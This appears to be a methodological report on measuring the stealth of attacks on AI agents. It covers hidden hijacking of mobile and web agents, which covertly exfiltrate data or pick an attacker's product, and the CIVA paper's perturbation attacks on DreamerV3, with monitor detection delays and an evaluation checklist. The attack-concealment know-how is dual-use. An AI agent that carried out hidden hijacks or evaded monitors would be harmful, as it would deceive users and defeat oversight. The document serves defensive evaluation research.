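About two-thirds of successful attacks on the two Gemini agents left the user's task intact. Jin and colleagues say MobileProbe's rate is substantially higher than every other method's, but on GUI-Owl it is level with PAIR's. The GUI-Owl figure is also based on little data. The benchmark has 55 attacks that aim to steal information or make unauthorised changes. If GUI-Owl completes 26.5% of the corresponding user tasks when it isn't attacked, only about 15 of them count towards the rate. With three runs of each and an attack success rate of about 87%, I calculate that a 95% interval would span roughly 32% to 62%, treating runs as independent.

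The rate covers only attacks that succeed, so an attack that rarely works can still score well. An attack that works 10% of the time and never disrupts the task has a rate of 100%, but only 10% of attempts produce a hidden success. One that works 90% of the time and disrupts the task in half of those cases has a rate of 50%, but 45% of attempts produce a hidden success (own arithmetic). Researchers should report this share of all attempts alongside the rate. They should also rerun the same tasks without an attack, because an agent that completed a task once may fail the next time for unrelated reasons.

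A user may notice an attack even when the agent completes the task. Suppose an agent replies to an email as requested and also forwards the conversation to a stranger. The reply is correct, so the attack counts as hidden, but the forwarded message may be in the sent folder. The attack also adds steps to the run. The tasks that Jin and colleagues built on take 27.8 steps on average, so three more would lengthen a typical run by about 11% (own arithmetic). Few people would notice the delay, but a log of the agent's actions would show what happened. Other evidence may appear days later, such as a reply from the stranger or an unfamiliar charge on a bank statement.

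A failed task does not always reveal an attack, either. Without any interference, Gemini-3.1-Pro fails 45.4% of the benchmark's tasks and GUI-Owl fails 73.5% (own arithmetic), so their users would have good reason to blame a failure on an ordinary mistake. In this respect, the Stealth Hijacking Rate may understate how often an attack goes unnoticed.

How Jin and colleagues define success also affects the rate. A text attack usually succeeds only if a program confirms that the agent caused the intended harm, such as sending private information to the attacker. A fake dialog succeeds as soon as the agent taps "Accept". The agent can easily return to its task after one tap, and if nothing harmful follows, there is no harm for the user to discover. Rates for text attacks and fake dialogs should therefore be reported separately.

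Researchers could measure concealment directly by showing users what they would normally see after a run, including the agent's closing message, any notifications and the state of their accounts. Some users would see the results of clean runs and others those of attacked runs, and all would say whether the agent did only what they had asked. Asking again after a week would capture some of the later consequences. A separate check of the logs would show what an administrator could have found.

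Attacks that influence a choice are particularly hard to classify. When WebMirage makes an agent buy the attacker's guitar, the user still receives a guitar, and it may be cheap and brightly coloured. When Han and colleagues ran SeeAct to the end of its tasks, it chose the attacker's item and completed the purchase, booking or selection in 86.9% of them. Whether the original task counts as completed depends on how precisely the user described it. If the request is vague, a harmful choice is more likely to look reasonable.

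Han and colleagues report a mis-trigger rate, the share of decisions in which the agent selects the attacker's item although it has nothing to do with the request. An agent that bought a guitar when asked for a carpet would soon reveal the attack. WebMirage's altered photo caused such mistakes in only 1.8% to 3.0% of decisions. Han and colleagues also tested WebGuard, a defence that assesses whether a proposed action is risky, and it left the attack's success rate unchanged at 91.9%. Shopping agents normally click on products, so a monitor would have to examine why the agent chose that product over the others.

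## Combining the measures: a worked evaluation

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published tests of CIVA that took several measures from the same runs. The tests covered six attacks on three tasks, and the best attack often depended on the measure.

### The CIVA experiment

The victim is DreamerV3, which Wang and colleagues trained separately on each of three tasks and then froze. The tasks are walker (the simulated walking robot), Pong and Crafter, a survival game that rewards the agent for unlocking achievements. The agent receives colour frames of 64 × 64 pixels. Each attack begins after step 200 of a 1,000-step episode and may change any colour value by up to 24 levels out of 255. Every attacker has full access to the victim's network, and every attack runs for one episode with each of five random seeds.

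CIVA first collects 600 perturbations that lower the victim's estimate of its future reward and extracts the 32 patterns that best account for them. During the attacked episode, it adds only mixtures of those patterns, blending each mixture with the previous one so that the perturbation changes slowly.

Two of the five competing attacks, MAD and DAPGD, are designed to push the agent's action probabilities as far as possible from their clean values. MAD is the KL-maximising attack that Zhang and colleagues tested on their robots. UAP-RL adds one fixed pattern to every frame, and PA-AD trains a second agent to choose the perturbations. The fifth is an adaptation of the illusory attack.

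The first table gives the results on walker, where the average return without an attack was 952.25.

| Attack | Average return | Return drop | Action-KL | TempAbs | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | 934.71 | 1.84% | 0.753 | 9.126 | 0.748 |
| UAP-RL | 730.86 | 23.25% | 1.000 | 0 | 0.656 |
| PA-AD | 786.75 | 17.38% | 1.35 | 19.97 | 0.35 |
| Illusory (adapted) | 795.13 | 16.50% | 1.018 | 10.97 | 0.445 |
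| DAPGD | 773.33 | 18.79% | 0.775 | 12.31 | 0.501 |
| CIVA | 703.97 | 26.07% | 1.130 | 0.646 | 0.710 |

On Pong, the unattacked agent won every point, for a return of 21.

| Attack | Average return | Return drop | Action-KL | TempAbs | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | 7 | 66.67% | 0.155 | 4.357 | 0.864 |
| UAP-RL | 18 | 14.29% | 0.098 | 0 | 0.344 |
| PA-AD | 17 | 19.05% | 0.069 | 4.029 | 0.697 |
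| Illusory (adapted) | 16 | 23.81% | 0.138 | 9.570 | 0.599 |
| DAPGD | 19 | 9.52% | 0.080 | 17.194 | 0.719 |
| CIVA | 3 | 85.71% | 0.184 | 0.394 | 0.566 |

On Crafter, CIVA and UAP-RL tied for the largest drop, at 29.70%. CIVA had the highest SSIM (0.970) and the second-lowest TempAbs (0.27), after UAP-RL.

Wang and colleagues conclude that CIVA consistently outperforms the other five attacks. They say it does the most damage while keeping the perturbation smooth over time and its SSIM within 0.04 to 0.30 of MAD's.

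### Rereading the results

CIVA has the largest drop on walker and Pong. But an average return of 3 on Pong means the attacked agent still outscored its opponent on average. The paper gives no losing rate, so the agent may have won all five games.

CIVA's SSIM on Pong is also lower than that of four of its five rivals. MAD scores 0.864 and still cuts the return by two-thirds, so by this measure an attacker worried about single frames might prefer MAD. The stated gap of up to 0.30 is accurate, but it is more than half the difference between the best and worst SSIM on that game (own arithmetic).

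UAP-RL has a TempAbs of zero but the lowest SSIM on Pong. Wang and colleagues argue that its fixed pattern limits its damage there. That can't be a general rule, because UAP-RL came second on walker and tied for first on Crafter.

Some of the rankings may be due to chance. On walker, CIVA reduced the agent's return by about 27 points more than UAP-RL did. The paper doesn't report how much returns varied between episodes. With five independent episodes per attack, the difference would be significant in a standard two-sided test only if the standard deviation of returns under each attack were below about 18 (own arithmetic).

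All seven Crafter averages end in .10, so they differ by whole numbers, as the Pong averages do. If every fifth of a point were equally likely, all seven would share the same decimal by chance about once in 16,000 times (own arithmetic). The five games in each test may have gone almost identically, and would then provide much less evidence than five independent games.

CIVA's SSIM is 0.566 on Pong and 0.970 on Crafter with the same budget. Busier pictures tend to raise SSIM, but MAD's SSIM is almost the same on both games (0.864 and 0.874), so CIVA probably made smaller changes on Crafter. The average size of the perturbation would show whether it did.

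The row labelled "Illusory" tests a substitute for the attack that Franzmeyer and colleagues designed. The substitute replaces their limit on trajectory KL with a penalty on the perceptual distance between each altered frame and a predicted clean one. There was a practical reason for the change, since Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) say in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that the original doesn't scale to images. But a poor score for the substitute is no evidence that the original is easy to notice. The result also depends on the weight of the penalty, so a fair comparison would try several weights.

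The CIVA paper reports no human study and no test against a detector. Sun and colleagues show a frame from a driving simulator with noise of up to 15 levels and call it "easily recognizable". This is only their own judgement of a different kind of picture, but it makes stealth at 24 levels hard to accept without testing.

### What the ablation adds

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method at a time. Wang and colleagues tested four variants of CIVA on walker.

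| Variant | Return drop | Action-KL | TempAbs | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CIVA | 26.07% | 1.130 | 0.646 | 0.710 |
| Random patterns | 6.90% | 0.058 | 0.844 | 0.612 |
| Full-pixel search, no patterns or smoothing | 12.61% | 0.730 | 3.235 | 0.908 |
| No smoothing | 26.84% | 0.798 | 1.750 | 0.675 |
| Patterns based on predicted immediate reward | 4.84% | 1.054 | 0.542 | 0.833 |

Full-pixel search ranks as the stealthiest of the five variants by SSIM alone and the least stealthy by TempAbs alone.

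CIVA uses both patterns and smoothing, while full-pixel search uses neither, so it is fairer to compare each with the variant that has patterns but no smoothing. Adding patterns to full-pixel search more than doubles the damage and nearly halves TempAbs, but lowers SSIM from 0.908 to 0.675. Adding smoothing then cuts TempAbs by almost two-thirds and slightly raises SSIM. Damage is also 0.77 percentage points lower with smoothing, a difference of about 7 points of return, but with five episodes this could easily be chance.

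The last variant changes the agent's behaviour almost as much as CIVA does but reduces its return by less than 5%. Random patterns barely change the agent's behaviour but reduce its return slightly more. Ranking these two variants by Action-KL would therefore put the less harmful one far ahead.

### Attacks that no rival beats on every measure

One way to compare attacks without weighting the measures is to remove each attack for which another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The remaining attacks form the trade-off front, also known as the Pareto front.

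On walker, using return drop, TempAbs and SSIM, CIVA beats PA-AD, DAPGD and the adapted illusory attack outright. It doesn't beat UAP-RL, which has a lower TempAbs, or MAD, which has a higher SSIM. The table shows how the front changes with the task and the measures (own calculation).

| Task | Measures | Attacks on the front |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | Drop, TempAbs, SSIM | CIVA, UAP-RL, MAD |
| Walker | The same, plus Action-KL as exposure (lower is better) | CIVA, UAP-RL, MAD, DAPGD |
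| Walker | The same, plus Action-KL as impact (higher is better) | CIVA, UAP-RL, MAD, PA-AD |
| Pong | Drop, TempAbs, SSIM | CIVA, UAP-RL, MAD, PA-AD |
| Crafter | Drop, TempAbs, SSIM | CIVA, UAP-RL |

Being on the front is only a weak reason to prefer an attack. If each measure ranked six attacks independently at random, an average of 3.7 would be on a three-measure front and 4.7 on a four-measure front (own arithmetic). Small differences can also determine whether an attack is on the front. PA-AD is on the Pong front only because its TempAbs is 4.03 and MAD's is 4.36.

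An attack that does nothing would always be on the front, because its return drop and TempAbs are zero and its SSIM is 1. MAD does little more on walker, where it lowers the return by only 1.84%. An evaluator should therefore set a minimum return drop before comparing attacks. With a minimum of 10%, only CIVA and UAP-RL remain on the three-measure walker front.

The front also depends on which attacks the evaluator includes. On walker, the full-pixel variant from the ablation does more damage than MAD, with a lower TempAbs and a higher SSIM, so including it would remove MAD from the front.

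### How quickly a monitor could react to CIVA

Action-KL roughly indicates how easily a monitor that can see the true state could detect an attack. By the Stein's lemma estimate, the monitor would need about 4 steps on walker, 25 on Pong and 14 on Crafter to reduce its miss rate for CIVA to 1%. On Pong, CIVA would be the quickest of the six attacks to detect, while PA-AD would take about 67 steps (own arithmetic).

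These figures assume that the monitor knows the agent's action probabilities with and without the attack, that steps are independent and that the agent's memory has no effect. They are also optimistic over so few steps. In the Gaussian case, keeping both misses and false alarms to 1% would take about 10 steps on walker and 59 on Pong. At 15 observations per second, 59 steps last about four seconds (own arithmetic). A monitor with this knowledge could therefore detect an 800-step attack early, however smooth the perturbation looked.

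### Tables and trade-off curves

A table of separate measures is the safest default because readers with different observers in mind can use different columns. It works best when each column has a stated purpose. Sun and colleagues distinguish three properties of an altered frame and choose measures for each:

- To judge whether the frame looks like something the environment could produce, they use the error of an autoencoder trained on clean frames.
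- To judge whether it fits the frames before it, they use the Wasserstein-1 distance, which measures how much one distribution must shift to match another.
- To judge whether it stays close to the true state, they use SSIM and LPIPS.

Their driving example shows why these need separate columns. One version of their attack removes a pedestrian from the car's view, and another shows the car already past the crossing. The second sequence is internally consistent but far from the true scene. It could therefore fool an observer who sees only the altered frames, but not one who knows where the car is.

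A trade-off curve shows how an attack's damage changes with its detectability as the attacker becomes bolder, whereas a table usually shows each attack at a single setting. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) plots such curves for a simulated stock-control problem. The attacker in that paper changes the agent's actions before they reach the environment, not its observations, but the same method of comparison also works for attacks on observations.

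They measure detectability by the information rate I, the average number of nats of evidence that each attacked step provides. If a detector raises a false alarm once every T steps on average, the shortest achievable delay before it detects an attack is roughly

ln(T) / I

when T is large. With T = 10,000 and I = 0.1, the delay is about 92 steps. Halving the information rate doubles it (own arithmetic).

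Russo and Proutiere also show how to use an upper bound on the information rate to calculate the least detectable attack that reduces the average reward to a chosen level. The calculation requires a known model of the environment, so it suits small problems better than video games. Where the calculation is possible, the evaluator can compare an attack with the least detectable one as well as with other published attacks.

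The CIVA tests give one data point per attack on each task because every attack uses the full 24-level budget. Repeating them with budgets of 4, 8 and 16 levels would show whether CIVA keeps its lead when the perturbation is harder to see.

### Comparing attacks at equal damage or equal detectability

An evaluator can compare how easy it is to detect attacks that do the same damage, instead of giving every attack the same budget. When Russo and Proutiere did this, an attack with a limit on its information rate took about three times as long to detect as one with a limit on the size of its changes.

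The evaluator can also hold detectability fixed and compare damage. The following figures are invented for illustration, and the detector has the same false-alarm rate throughout.

| Budget | Attack A: drop | Attack A: detected | Attack B: drop | Attack B: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 5% | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| 16/255 | 15% | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| 24/255 | 26% | 60% | 14% | 12% |

At 24/255, attack A does nearly twice as much damage as attack B. But if the attacker can accept a detection rate of at most 10%, attack B does more damage. Attack A is then limited to a budget just above 10 levels and lowers the return by about 8%, while attack B can use 20 levels and lowers it by about 12%. These figures are our own estimates, interpolated between the rows. The evaluator should run both attacks at these budgets to confirm them, since detection rates may not change evenly between settings.

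This comparison is directly useful in practice, but its result applies to only one observer. Detection-adjusted damage is simpler and suits a defender who can stop the agent as soon as the alarm sounds. Comparing attacks at equal detectability is more useful when a single alarm could end the attacker's campaign.

### A single score

The Deep-Attack metric, from Li and colleagues, combines damage and attack frequency in one number:

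score = α(S − A) + (1 − α)D.

S is the share of attacks that change the victim's action, and A is the share of steps attacked. D is the gap between the best possible return and the attacked return, divided by the full range of returns. Li and colleagues set the weight α to 0.5.

They give three examples from Pong:

| Average return | Actions changed (S) | Steps attacked (A) | Damage (D) | Score |
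|---|---|---|---|---|
| −9.38 | 100% | 56% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| −8.69 | 100% | 15% | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| −11.44 | 98% | 4% | 0.77 | 0.86 |

The first two attacks do almost the same damage, but the second alters far fewer frames and scores higher. The returns alone would not show that difference.

The formula gives odd results at the extremes. An attack that changes one harmless action in a long episode scores about 0.5, and so does one that alters every frame, changes every action and makes the agent lose every point (own arithmetic). In the main Pong results, all three attacks that used the C&W method scored 0.15 or less, so the harmless attack would have scored higher than any of them.

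The score also penalises any attack that runs continuously, however faint its changes. CIVA attacks 80% of steps, so it could score at most 0.31 on Pong even if every attack changed the action (this report's calculation).

Any single score fixes how much of one kind of success offsets another. With α at 0.5, attacking an extra 10% of steps cancels out 4.2 points of damage in Pong. Adding a weighted SSIM to CIVA's return drop would create the same problem. MAD would overtake CIVA on Pong if 0.1 of SSIM counted for more than 6.4 percentage points of return drop (own arithmetic). No experiment can show that a given weight is right, because the right weight depends on what the attacker and defender stand to lose.

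Publishing the components alongside a combined score makes the score less misleading, because readers can see how attacks differ on each measure. For attacks on DreamerV3, *WMAttack* (2026) lists a Utility score, the return drop, and a "Flip" rate for changed actions. The attacks on Breakout and Asterix have the same Utility, 0.370, but return drops of 88% and 78%. On Freeway, the attack has a Flip rate of 52% and a return drop of zero.

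### Running an evaluation

1. State the claim before running the attack. Name the observer, what it can see, how long the attack must escape notice and the acceptable false-alarm rate. Set the smallest amount of damage that will count as harm.

2. Choose several victims and tasks. *ARB4WM* (2026) evaluates four agents that share Dreamer's general structure but learn in different ways. In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026), one of four models resisted attacks on its predictions of what would happen next, because its predictor receives no direct input from the observation. The results also varied with the environment. A claim about world-model agents in general therefore needs more than one kind of victim.

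3. Choose the attacks and run each at several budgets. Include random noise and a fixed pattern, and give every attacker the same number of tries and the same opportunity to tune its settings. If an adapted rival differs from the published one, give it a different name.

4. Use a pilot run to set the number of episodes. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 50. Detecting a difference as small as the one between CIVA and UAP-RL on walker would then take about 55 episodes per attack, for an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level (own arithmetic).

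5. Run clean and attacked episodes from the same seeds, and save enough to calculate every measure from the same runs. This includes the clean and altered frames after rounding and clipping, the action probabilities for both, and the action and reward at every step. For an agent with memory, save its internal state too.

6. Calculate damage with an interval. Give the raw returns, the lowest possible return and the share of failed tasks, and separate the reward earned before the attack from the reward earned after it.

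7. Calculate the image and timing measures. Report SSIM and LPIPS with their settings, the worst frames and the average size of the perturbation. Accompany TempAbs with the onset and peak changes, and check whether the sequence follows the environment's dynamics.

8. Test the observer named in the first step with a human study or a retrained detector, and include clean cases in either test.

9. If the evaluation also recommends a defence, let the attacker adapt to it. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) trained attackers against a detector and a denoiser together. In one test on a simulated robot, the defended agent's reward fell by 28% compared with its reward under attackers who did not know about the defence.

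10. Publish the separate measures first, then the trade-off curve or the comparison at equal detectability. If a single score is necessary, fix its weights before seeing the results and show whether other reasonable weights would change the ranking. Release the results for individual episodes so that others can recalculate it.

### Checking a published claim

- **Who failed to notice the attack?** If the paper tested no person or detector, it supports a claim about measured distortion, not about stealth.
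- **How often did the observer flag clean cases?** A low detection rate could come from an observer that hardly ever raises an alarm.
- **Do the damage and stealth figures come from the same runs?** An attack may be harmful at one budget and hard to notice only at another. The CIVA paper passes this check.
- **Did the attack optimise the measure that the paper uses as evidence?** CIVA's smoothing step directly reduces changes between frames, so its low TempAbs shows that the smoothing worked. Its SSIM is more independent, because the search did not use it.
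- **Could chance explain the ranking?** Look for the number of episodes, the spread and the results for individual seeds.
- **Are the rivals the attacks their names suggest?** An adaptation may leave out the part that made the original hard to detect.
- **Does the claim go further than the test?** Results for one victim, one budget or single frames don't establish stealth for other agents, larger changes or whole episodes.
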